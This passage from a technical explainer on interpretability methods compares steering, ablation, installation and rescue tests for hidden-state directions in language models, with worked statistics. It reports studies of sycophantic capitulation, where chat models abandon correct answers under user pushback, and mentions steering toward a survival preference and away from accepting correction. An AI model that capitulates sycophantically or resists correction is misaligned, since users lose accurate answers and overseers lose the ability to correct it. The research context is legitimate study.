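Strong edits can also make the effects of adding and subtracting a vector differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the concept. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, estimated vectors for mathematical concepts in two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models wrote about a concept, such as metric spaces, while Gangloff added or subtracted the vector of a broader concept that includes it, such as topological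 spaces. Gangloff then fed the finished text back into the unedited model and measured the text's projection onto the broader concept's vector.

This projection moved in the intended direction only within a narrow range of doses. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this range was 0.15 to 0.55 times the typical length of the hidden state. At doses of 1.3 times that length or more, the texts were incoherent. In the texts Gangloff inspected, adding the direction produced repeated connecting words, while subtracting it produced stray punctuation.

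Subtracting a concept should lower the text's projection onto its vector. At these doses it raised the projection by 28 to 209 standard deviations, while adding changed it by between −12 and +3. This rise is weak evidence that the vector had the wrong sign, because subtracting also raised the projections onto many other concept vectors, and the broader concept ranked only between 62nd and 68th out of 136 for the size of its rise. The punctuation in the text probably caused the rise.

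If a strong edit acts as a nearly constant bias on the token scores, adding and subtracting the direction should produce different nonsense, because reversing the edit gives different tokens the highest scores. The signed part can therefore be very large even when the text is meaningless. Researchers should calculate it only at doses where both edits leave the text readable.

### When only one sign has an effect

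If only adding or only subtracting the direction has a measured effect, the model may be using the direction in a one-sided way, or the measurement may have been unable to register a change the other way.

**Ceilings and floors.** Suppose a model gives the target answer with 95% probability, and an edit shifts the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 2 in either direction. Adding raises the probability to 99.3% (+4 points) and subtracting lowers it to 72% (−23 points), although the log-odds shift by the same amount. Starting from 50%, the changes would be +38 and −38 points. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by recording log-odds and choosing prompts whose unedited scores are near the middle of the scale.

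In a study of output length, both the limit and the unit of measurement affect which sign seems stronger. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a probe to predict how many tokens a model still has to write. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B along the probe's direction while it solved 1,319 school mathematics problems. These are the results at layer 24, where a ratio of 1 means the same length as without the edit:

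| Size of α | Length ratio, subtracting | Length ratio, adding | Answers at the token limit, adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.65 | 1.21 | 2.1% |
| 12 | 0.39 | 2.99 | 58.0% |

At α = 8, subtracting the direction divides the answer length by about 1.5, while adding it multiplies the length by only 1.2. At α = 12, the factors are about 2.6 and 3.0, so adding looks slightly stronger. In tokens, the difference at α = 12 is much larger. Subtracting shortens the average answer from 227 tokens to 111, while adding lengthens it to 741. Even that understates the effect of adding, because 58% of the answers were cut off at the limit of 1,024 tokens. Some of them may have run that long because the model failed to stop, rather than because it planned a longer answer.

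Adding and subtracting the direction did not always have opposite effects. At layer 8, adding it with α = 4 shortened the answers to 0.83 of their normal length, and subtracting it with α = −4 shortened them to 0.60. At the same layer with α = 8, the answers were about three times as long as normal, and 82.5% of them reached the length limit.

Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range up to 8 after looking at the results. They didn't test a random direction, so they don't claim to have shown that the effect on length is specific to the probe's direction. They do regard the opposite effects at layer 24 as consistent with a specific effect. This support is fairly weak, because many directions might make answers a little longer with one sign and a little shorter with the other. A steady change from 0.65 to 1.21 is more than one would expect from a typical small slope, but only control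 directions could show how unusual it is.

Adding a direction can weaken a property that a text already shows. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, such as refusal and a preference for its own survival. On test questions where the unedited model already favoured the target answer, adding the difference-in-means direction lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviours. The drop was 53.25 percentage points for survival, 44.44 for accepting correction and 6.61 for the least affected behaviour.

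Im and Li attribute this to how the vector is estimated. The difference in means is the best fixed step from examples without a behaviour to examples with it. Suppose that, along the vector, examples without the behaviour project to 1 and examples with it project to 4. Adding 3 moves the first group to 4, as intended, but moves the second to 7, which may be far outside the natural range.

General damage could also explain some of the harm. An edit that made the model choose at random would help on questions it had been getting wrong and hurt on those it had been getting right. But it would leave the target answer with a probability of about 50%, and in the survival result that probability fell by 53.25 points, which would put it below 47% even if it had started at 100%. Random choice between the two answers therefore doesn't fully explain that result.

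The average effect of adding a direction depends on how many of the prompts already show the property. If nearly all of them do, adding the direction may push the property too far while subtracting it removes the property, so both edits make the text worse. This could happen with a direction the model uses in every story. Reporting results separately for prompts with low, middling and high projections onto the direction before the edit would show whether it does.

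Many units in a transformer's MLPs produce little or no output until their input passes a threshold. For example, if a simplified unit computes max(0, h·u − 5) and a story's projection h·u is 4, the unit outputs 0. Adding 2u raises the projection to 6 and the output to 1, while subtracting 2u lowers the projection to 2 and leaves the output at 0. The effects are unequal even though the unit depends directly on the direction.

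A threshold might explain why adding and subtracting a concept began to affect the text at different doses in Gangloff's smaller model. Subtracting had an effect from a dose of 0.24, but adding had one only from 0.36. In the larger model, both began to have an effect at 0.15. A researcher who tested only the dose of 0.24 would have found that only subtracting worked in the smaller model, but that both worked in the larger one.

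The asymmetry in Gangloff's experiment also depended on the measure. In the smaller model, the unedited text named the broader concept 0.51 times per 100 words. At a dose of 0.36, adding the direction raised this rate to 0.69 and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.43. A language model also rated how much the edited texts were about the concept, with negative scores meaning less than the unedited text. The score was −0.18 after subtraction and not clearly different from zero after addition. But random directions gave a score of −0.11, so most of the decrease after subtraction may have come from general disturbance.

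**Unequal effective dose.** Adding and subtracting the same multiple of a direction can turn a hidden state by very different angles. For example, the state (3, 4, 0) is at 37° to the direction u = (0, 1, 0). Adding 4u turns it 16° towards u, and subtracting 4u turns it 53° away. Because of rescaling, later layers respond largely to the state's angle, so the subtraction is effectively a dose more than three times as large.

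One remedy is to rotate the state by the same angle each way without changing its length. *ORBIT* (2026) builds on a method of this kind called Angular Steering, and describes adding a vector as an approximation to rotation for small angles. Equal rotations aren't always possible, though. The state in the example is 37° from u, so rotating it towards u by more than 37° would take it past u.

Sometimes the researcher uses different doses for adding and subtracting. Im and Li picked the best multiplier for each separately, between 0.5 and 3 in size. This is sensible for comparing steering methods, but a gap between their positive and negative results could come from the size of the edit as well as its sign.

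Adding and subtracting a direction that combines several properties can have unequal effects if its components respond differently to reversal. Suppose one component makes a text more story-like when added and less story-like when subtracted, which raises or lowers the score by 10 points, while the other disturbs the grammar and lowers the score by 8 points in both cases. Adding the direction then changes the score by +2, and subtracting it changes the score by −18. If both components reverse fully, the effects are equal in size. For example, if adding the direction raises the score by 10 points through one component and lowers it by 4 through the other, adding gives +6 and subtracting gives −6.

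*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a way to look for such components by splitting a steering vector into several basis vectors and steering the model with each one. The researchers then use a language model to compare the steered answers with unedited ones and infer what each basis vector does. Adding and subtracting each basis vector would extend this method to asymmetry, because it would show whether one component causes the harm common to both signs while another causes the effect that reverses.

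## Why can a direction pass one causal test and fail another?

Adding a direction to a model's hidden states (steering) can change the text even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, because a large addition can trigger computations that ordinary text doesn't. Ablation, which removes the direction, can leave the text unchanged even when the model does use it, because the same information may be available elsewhere. A direction can therefore pass one of these tests and fail the other even when both experiments are sound. The results can also differ because one test was too weak to detect an effect.

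### Four claims about a direction

Che and Li separate four claims that researchers often merge.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The projection differs between texts with and without the property | Classifying held-out texts |
| Control | Pushing the projection changes the behaviour | Steering |
| Sufficiency | The projection's natural value is enough to produce the behaviour | Installation |
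| Use | The model's own computation depends on the projection | Removal and downstream rescue |

A model can use a direction without needing it, just as most people use both kidneys but can live with one.

The tests for sufficiency and use need pairs of matched inputs. Let c₁ be an input that shows the behaviour and c₀ a matched input that doesn't, and let Z₁ and Z₀ be the direction's natural values on them. Y(c, z) is the behaviour on input c when the researcher sets the projection to z. The natural difference is

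D = mean of Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation copies the value from c₁ into c₀, and removal copies the value from c₀ into c₁. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the natural difference:

installation = mean of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / D
removal = mean of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / D

Downstream rescue begins with an edit at an earlier layer that weakens the behaviour. The researcher keeps that edit in place, restores the direction's natural value at a later layer, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. If Y_U is the behaviour after the early edit alone and Y_R the behaviour after the restoration, then

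rescue = mean of (Y_R − Y_U) / mean of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

For example, Che and Li gave Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct 400 questions about films, songs, cities and basketball players known to the model, and 400 matched questions about unknown ones. They counted how often it abstained, which means it gave no real answer, for instance by replying that it didn't know. It abstained on 120 of the known questions and 299 of the unknown ones, a natural difference of 179.

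They then edited a difference-in-means direction for known versus unknown items at layer 15, on the last token of each name. Before the edits, the model abstained on 120 known items and 299 unknown items, a gap of 179. Installing the unknown values on known items raised abstentions from 120 to 280, or 0.89 of the gap (160/179). Removing those values from unknown items lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287, or 0.07 of the gap (12/179). In the rescue test, an edit at layer 12 lowered abstentions from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction at layer 15 raised them to 262, which reversed 0.26 of the drop (13/50).

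### A strong push and a natural value

Che and Li also tested two SAE features in Gemma 2 2B-IT that earlier work had linked to recognising names. One is more active on names familiar to the model and the other, the unknown-name feature, on unfamiliar names. Adding the unknown-name feature's direction to the hidden states, from the name to the end of the prompt, raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions. Many researchers would take this as evidence that the model uses the feature to determine whether it answers.

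However, the push raised the feature's activation to about 118. Across 400 similar questions without any edit, the median activation was 4.8 and the maximum was 31.7. On those questions, Che and Li set the activation to a chosen value only at the last token of the name.

| Activation at the name | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, as under steering | 49.0% |

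The natural value changed abstention by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), while the extreme value changed it by 12.0. These two edits, in the last two rows of the table, differ only in size, and their effects differ by 10.5 points (6.4 to 14.6). The original effect of 46 points isn't directly comparable with either number, because that experiment edited several tokens.

For the known-name feature, Che and Li compared questions with a common name ("What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?") to questions with a rare one ("What genre is BFP4F?"). Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. The advantage was therefore carried by the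 hidden state at that token, but not by this feature.

Values that occur naturally can have large effects with this method. Che and Li set the projection onto a refusal direction in the same model, at a single token, to its average on refused prompts, and refusal rose by 29 points.

### When installation and removal disagree

The full results include a set of 147 SAE features for grammatical number in Pythia-70M, a very small model. For this set, the behaviour was the model's preference for "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses".

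| What was edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

In Llama, the direction's value was nearly enough to produce abstention, but removing the direction had little effect. In Gemma, removal had the larger effect. To see how both patterns can arise, suppose that two signals, A and B, are each 1 for unknown names and 0 for known ones, and that a researcher edits only A.

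| Rule for abstaining | Installation of A | Removal of A | Rescue by restoring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both signals are required | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If either signal is enough to make the model abstain, installing A makes it abstain on known names, but removing A from an unknown name does nothing because B is still there. If the model requires both signals, removing A stops it from abstaining, but installing A does nothing without B. Che and Li take the larger of removal and rescue as their measure of use because either one can miss a dependence that the other detects.

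Gemma's three numbers resemble those expected under the rule that requires both signals. Llama's installation and removal values resemble those expected under the rule where either signal is enough, but its rescue value doesn't. Under that rule, restoring one signal should have brought back nearly all of the lost abstention, but it brought back about a quarter. Redundancy is a plausible explanation for Llama's small removal effect, but it doesn't explain the low rescue value. The edit at layer 12 may have reduced abstention partly through something other than familiarity with the name.

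The direction for grammatical number probably scored high on all three measures because the model had few other ways to get the number. The prompts had only two tokens, "The" and the noun, so the model could get the number only from the noun. Che and Li edited the noun's hidden state after each of the model's six layers. In the tests on names, they edited only one layer, and several tokens followed the name.

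Even so, the result depended on the method used to write the values into the model. The scores in the table come from adding the features' directions to the hidden state in the requested amounts. With another method, the SAE's measurements matched the requested values far more precisely, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56, while removal rose slightly to 0.98. Later layers take the hidden state as input, not the SAE's measurements of it, so an edit can match the requested measurements more closely and still imitate the natural state less well.

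### Copies, other tokens and self-repair

Ablation understates how much a model uses a direction if the edit misses copies of the information elsewhere, such as at other tokens. In "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", attention may have copied the model's familiarity with the film from its name to later tokens before layer 15. Editing the name's hidden state at layer 15 would leave those copies in place. The refusal experiment fits this explanation, since ablating the direction at every layer and token had a far larger effect than removing it at one site.

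Several layers can also write the same information. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and gets everything else right. They estimated a direction for "minus" and measured the written sign's lead, which is its score minus the opposite sign's score. Removing the direction from one layer's contribution usually changed the lead very little. Removing it from five late layers together lowered the lead in Llama-3.3-70B by 4.25 when the model calculated determinants and by 7.09 when it integrated. Both drops were larger than those from any of 40 random sets of five layers.

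In Mistral-Small and Phi-4, removal from five layers had almost no effect either. Subtracting the direction at high strength told these two models apart:

| Model | Wrong minus signs changed, determinants | Wrong minus signs changed, integrals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 76% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 37% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 4% |

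A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs. Mistral therefore passed the steering test and failed the removal test. But the steering push also overturned most of its correct plus signs, which is strange for an edit meant to take away a minus signal. Steering clearly affected Mistral, but that is poor evidence that the model normally relies on this direction. The push was much more selective in Llama. On determinants, it overturned 95% of correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs, so the direction seems to track "minus" rather than "mistake".

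Phi failed both tests, as Agarwal and colleagues had predicted before they scored the held-out data. It writes the sign across about 15 layers and has a median lead of 17.8 on wrong determinant signs. Replacing the outputs of the 15 most important layers with their averages lowered that lead by only 1.34. A stronger combination of edits lowered it much more, but rarely enough to change the sign. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the dose separately for each case, about half of the signs changed. Phi's near-zero rates are therefore partly due to counting only changed signs and using a dose that was small compared with the model's lead.

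Later parts of a model can also respond to an ablation in ways that hide its effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated. On most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of whatever they would have used from that layer. The developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so it hadn't learned to compensate from training with parts missing.

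Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single attention heads as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Part of this compensation needs no backup at all. Ablation usually shortens the final hidden state, so the scaling factor that the model divides it by falls from S to S′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer of a model where nothing else comes after it,

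Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·L + (S/S′)·ΔDE

where L is the original score. With L = 15, ΔDE = −0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling has hidden more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this mechanism.

They also found that self-repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so the ablated model predicted better than the intact one. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming models repair a fixed share of the damage. Removing a direction from more layers and tokens leaves fewer places for the information to survive, but also does more general damage, which can make the model seem more dependent on the direction than it is.

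### Pathways that the model does not normally use

Installing or removing a direction at natural values avoids the extreme pushes of steering, but it can still change the output even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens when a researcher copies the value along a direction from one input to another.

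Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 4 for stories and 0 for manuals, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 on all ordinary text, so this pathway is dormant. Take the direction u = (0.71, 0.71), which combines the two numbers equally. Stories, at (4, 0), project to 2.83 on u, and manuals, at (0, 0), project to 0, so u separates them perfectly.

Installing the story's value in a manual adds 2.83u, which moves the manual from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The later layers respond because the second number is now 2. Removal moves the story from (4, 0) to (2, −2), which also changes the output. Both tests show an effect, even though the researcher copied only natural values and the intact model never uses either number to distinguish stories from manuals.

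In this example, copying the whole story state into the manual would give (4, 0) and change nothing. A direction is suspect if copying it has a larger effect than copying the entire state it came from. Using the difference in means would also have avoided the problem, because it points along (1, 0) when the dormant number doesn't differ between the classes. The danger is greater when a researcher searches for the direction that changes the output most, because the search will favour directions that include a dormant part.

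The danger also depends on where the edit takes place. An MLP typically has about four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has dimensions, and its output matrix compresses them back down. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in the hidden-unit space therefore have no effect on anything later, so many signals there track a property but do nothing. Every later layer can read the residual stream, which leaves less room for signals that have no effect. Che and Li edited the residual stream, and they note that Makelov and colleagues consider it less prone to the illusion. The illusion can still occur there, because a natural projection combined with the rest of another text's state can be a combination that no ordinary text produces.

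### Reading a null result

An edit may have no clear effect because the model doesn't use the direction, or because the experiment had too few prompts, too small a dose, too coarse a measure or a poor estimate of the direction. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) use the term "finite-power null" for a result that means only that no effect was detectable with the sample and edit size used.

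Ding and Zhang studied yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes recovered the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9% of the time in every model, but the models' own answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a direction that separates ordinary causal questions from versions with cause and effect swapped. Removing it reduced the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities for the two versions by 96%, while removing a random direction left the divergence almost unchanged.

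Changing the direction's value did not reliably change the answers. For questions that contradict common sense, Ding and Zhang set the projection onto the direction to its average on ordinary questions, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 51.2%. With 80 questions, the 95% interval around the original accuracy is about 11 points either way, so they treat any change below roughly ten points as inconclusive.

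The dose was also small. The replacement moved the average projection from 24.1 to 26.3, about half a standard deviation, whereas full removal moves it to 0, which is 11 times as far. One test also measured a difference in probabilities, while the other counted correct answers. The two results therefore don't contradict each other.

A positive control (an edit that should have an effect if the method works) can show whether the outcome can change. Ding and Zhang copied the whole hidden state from questions the model had answered correctly into 42 it had answered wrongly, and 57% of the wrong answers became right. But they did this at the model's last layer, where copying the state also copies the next-token probabilities. The result confirms that the answers can change, but doesn't show that a moderate change along one direction would be detectable.

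The sample size largely determines how small an effect a study can find. If the same prompts run with and without the edit, the smallest average change that the study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × SD / √n

where SD is the standard deviation of the changes across prompts and n is the number of prompts. With an SD of 1 point, 15 prompts can detect a change of about 0.7 points and 50 prompts a change of about 0.4.

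In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) estimated two directions related to empathy in three chat models. Recognition tracks how well a reply shows understanding of someone's situation, and Resonance tracks how warmly it responds. A language model rated the replies from 1 to 7. In Llama and Qwen, ablating either direction at every layer had no clear effect on the ratings, but Jisun used only 15 prompts there and could have detected only effects of about one point or more. In Gemma, where Jisun used 50 prompts, ablating Recognition lowered the understanding rating by 0.40 points more than ablating random directions did. Jisun could easily have missed an effect of that size in Llama and Qwen.

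Adding the Recognition direction in Gemma had no measurable effect on understanding, but the measure was probably too coarse to tell whether this is also a case of passing one test and failing another. Besides the language model's ratings, Jisun used a classifier that scores replies from 0 to 2. To test it, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of equally warm replies in which only one reply per pair showed specific understanding, and the classifier did not reliably tell them apart. On 617 held-out examples, it never predicted the middle level. Jisun therefore calls the effect of adding Recognition unmeasurable and does not count it as a null.

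The drop after ablation was large enough for the classifier to detect, from 0.31 to 0.11. The ablated replies were also shorter, averaging 66 words instead of 100. Adjusting for length and for differences between prompts reduced the drop in the language model's rating from 0.40 to 0.13, and the remaining drop could be chance. The same adjustment left the classifier's drop almost unchanged at 0.19, so shorter replies don't fully explain that drop. More general damage might explain it, because the comparison used random directions, and ablating those removes little.

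Resonance had the opposite pattern in Qwen. Adding it raised the classifier's warmth score by 0.29, about 26% of the gap between replies to emotional and to neutral prompts. Ablating it had no clear effect, though that test used only 15 prompts. In Gemma, adding Resonance raised warmth by only 0.05. Jisun tripled the dose to check whether it had been too small. The text changed much more, but the warmth score never rose by more than 0.04, so a low dose probably doesn't explain the small effect.

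A poor estimate of the direction can produce a null result even if the sample, dose and measure are adequate. Suppose the model uses a direction t, but the estimate u has a cosine of only 0.3 with t because it also includes some other difference between the two sets of texts, such as formality. If that difference correlates with the property, u will classify texts well. Adding 10u also moves every state by 3 units along t, which may be enough to change the behaviour. But ablating u removes only 0.3², or 9%, of the signal along t. So u would pass the tests of association and control but fail the test of use, even though the model depends heavily on t.

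Two directions estimated for the same property can both detect and steer a behaviour, but only one of them may suppress it when ablated. A difference in means is especially prone to picking up an unwanted property when texts within each class vary a lot on that property and the classes also differ on it on average. One check is to remove the largest source of variation within the classes, estimate the direction again and compare the two estimates. If they point in very different directions, both should be ablated in separate tests.

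Che and Li's null result for the unknown-name feature is much stronger than most of these. They used 400 questions, confirmed that the activation reached the value they had requested, and had a positive control that worked at a single token. The interval excludes an increase of more than about 4 points. Their installation result for the same feature is less conclusive. With 148 pairs, the interval around 0.12 runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature could be responsible for a third of the natural difference or for none of it.

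### Steering both ways instead of ablating

Ablation often misses a dependence, so some researchers prefer to add and subtract a direction. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Many Are My Names*, a study of SAE features that distinguish a chat model's usual assistant voice from the characters it plays. SAEs often split one property among several features, so removing one leaves the rest. The model can also recover the information from another token. In a preliminary check, the researchers found that ablating single features rarely changed behaviour they already knew was tied to those features.

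Adding a feature's direction can change the output even if the model has other copies of the information. Testing both addition and subtraction shows what the feature promotes and what it suppresses. For example, Danilov and colleagues found that some features that made the text more vivid and literary when added brought back the assistant voice when subtracted.

These are good reasons to use steering to find out what a direction can do, but steering doesn't test whether the model ordinarily uses that direction. Danilov and colleagues pushed each feature by twice its highest activation in their data, and they acknowledge that this takes the model outside its ordinary conditions. Che and Li's experiment shows why that matters, because an extreme value changed abstention while a natural value barely did.

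Consistency doesn't rule out a general disturbance either. Danilov and colleagues required an effect to appear in at least 10 of 12 outputs in at least two of six groups, and 40% to 72% of random directions passed, depending on the layer. The kind of effect was more informative, since no random direction brought out the assistant's characteristic behaviour and most had no recognisable effect that held across different types of prompt. This is fairly good evidence of specific control, but it doesn't show whether the model uses those features at their natural values.

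If steering works and ablation doesn't, the model may have several copies of the information, or it may not use the direction at all. More steering can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that strong steering will work. Removing all the suspected copies together can distinguish them, as it did for the minus signs in Llama. Installing a natural value can also help. This should transfer the behaviour if any one copy is enough and do nothing if the model ignores the direction, provided that the edit doesn't activate a dormant pathway.

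## How is a whole experiment designed and read?

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether chat models rely on a direction when they drop a correct answer because the user objects. This behaviour, which they call capitulation, is a form of sycophancy. The study is a good one to follow from start to finish because they published their plan before collecting any data and described in detail what went wrong. However, it lacks some of the comparisons needed for a firm conclusion.

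### The task and the plan

The study covered eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568. The user then objected by expressing simple doubt, claiming expertise, expressing distress or citing what other people think. Each type of objection had five wordings. The model answered again, and another language model judged which answer it had settled on. A conversation counted as a reversal if the first answer was correct and the second was wrong, as a hold if the model kept its answer, and as an abandonment if the model withdrew its answer without giving another.

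Before running anything, Aamir and Bin Adil preregistered their study by recording six hypotheses, the thresholds for judging them, the list of models and the order of the experiments. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that experiments on language models especially need preregistration because another run requires few resources and there are many reasonable ways to set one up. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher who tried many versions and reported one could have reached almost any conclusion. Ablation offers similar freedom, since ten layers, four strengths, two replacement values and three quality measures give 240 possible results.

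A plan is most useful when it also lists the results that would count against the hypothesis. Pinto wrote down the null and unfavourable outcomes before each paid run of the steering experiments in chat and agent settings. Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that, at every model size, objections would make models abandon correct answers more often than fix wrong ones. In the smallest Qwen model, the rate of abandoning correct answers was 5.0 times the rate of fixing wrong ones. In the largest, the ratio was only 0.7, so the prediction failed, and they reported the failure.

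### Estimating and checking the direction

Some questions are harder than others, and a model is more likely to give up an answer it was unsure of. A plain difference in means between reversals and holds could therefore track the difficulty or topic of the question. Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this by taking the difference within each question and then averaging:

d = average over questions of (mean state before a reversal − mean state before a hold)

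They recorded the states at the last token of the prompt, just before the second answer. They could use only questions that produced both outcomes, which left 75 questions for Qwen2.5-7B.

This matching controls for the question but not for the type of objection. Each question had one conversation per type of objection, so when the model reversed its answer in one conversation and kept it in another, the objections were always of different types. Qwen2.5-7B reversed its answer after simple doubt but not after an emotional appeal on 49 questions, and did the opposite on only 15. The direction may therefore partly separate expressions of doubt from expressions of distress.

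There is some evidence of this in the first layer, where attention has only begun to combine the tokens and can hardly represent a coming reversal. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57.1% of that layer's attention heads distinguished reversals from holds better than their own shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25.0% in the middle layers. As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil estimated a separate direction within each type of objection. The cosines between these directions were all positive, but some were low, ranging from 0.100 to 0.501 in Qwen2.5-7B. The main direction probably tracks more than the wording of the objection, but the wording may still contribute.

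They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen reversal has a higher projection than a randomly chosen hold (chance is 0.5). For each question in turn, they estimated the direction from conversations about the other questions, then scored the conversations about that question. They left out whole questions rather than single conversations because conversations about the same question share most of their text.

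*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) shows how much lower a direction can score on held-out questions. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.814 on the data used to estimate it, but 0.53 when the researchers held out whole questions.

The plan accepted a direction only if its held-out AUROC was at least 0.70 and exceeded the average for shuffled labels by two standard deviations. Shuffling the labels within each question kept everything about the questions intact. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters reached 0.70: Qwen2.5-7B (0.778), Qwen2.5-14B (0.720) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.710).

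The margins need some caution because each score comes from the model's best layer, which tends to inflate it slightly. The paper gives no confidence intervals for AUROC. With about 150 reversals and 150 holds, a standard formula gives an uncertainty of roughly ±0.06, so the true values for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B may not differ much.

As a positive control, Aamir and Bin Adil used the same procedure to look for a direction that separates prompts with an objection from prompts without one. It scored 1.000 in all eight models. This shows that the recording and scoring worked, but the task is very easy because the two kinds of prompt contain visibly different text, so the result doesn't show that the procedure would detect a faint signal. A score below 0.70 is therefore weaker evidence of absence than they suggest.

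### Removing the direction

They then ablated the direction at every layer while the model answered questions they had not used to estimate the direction. The ablation also affected the model's first answers, so they compared only questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without the ablation.

| Model | AUROC | Questions | Reversals, no edit | Reversals, ablated | Change in points (95% interval) |
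|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632, rejected | 97 | 24.0% | 21.9% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710, accepted | 177 | 21.2% | 22.6% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778, accepted | 150 | 17.8% | 13.0% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation prevented about a quarter of the reversals. Abandonment fell only from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model was keeping its answers rather than avoiding the question. The ablation had no detectable effect in the other two models.

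The intervals come from resampling whole questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, each round involves drawing 150 questions at random, with repeats allowed, taking all four conversations for each, and recalculating the change. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 2,000 rounds.

Treating the 600 conversations as independent would usually make the interval too narrow. If the edit had the same effect on all four conversations about a question, they would contain no more information than one, and the correct interval would be twice as wide. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping related questions made the standard error on one reading test about three times larger. The same problem arises with repeated samples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculated the interval for 670 answers to 52 prompts as if there were only 52 observations.

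Aamir and Bin Adil removed no other direction from Qwen2.5-7B, which is the main gap in their ablation. Their negative control was the rejected direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a different model, so it can't show what an equally large removal along an unrelated direction would do in Qwen2.5-7B. For example, an edit that weakened the influence of the user's last message on the output would also reduce reversals. One could test for this by checking whether the ablated model also corrects fewer of its wrong answers after an objection.

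The null result in Llama-3.1-8B would be more informative with a positive control for the edit. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) included one. None of its steering methods reliably made a model more accurate on medical questions, but the same code could steer refusal, so a broken edit was unlikely to explain the failure.

### Does a better probe mean a larger effect?

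Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality, rather than statistical significance, predicts causal relevance. Only removing the direction with the highest AUROC had a clear effect. Removing the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no clear effect, even though it scored well above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.580.

Three models are too few to establish this pattern. If AUROC were unrelated to the effect of ablation, the highest-scoring direction would still have the largest effect one time in three. The estimates are also out of the predicted order, because removing the rejected direction lowered reversals by 2.1 points while removing the marginal one raised them by 1.4. And the models differ in size and training as well as in AUROC.

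The intervals overlap too, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether two effects differ. It is better to calculate the difference directly. For independent estimates, its standard error is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

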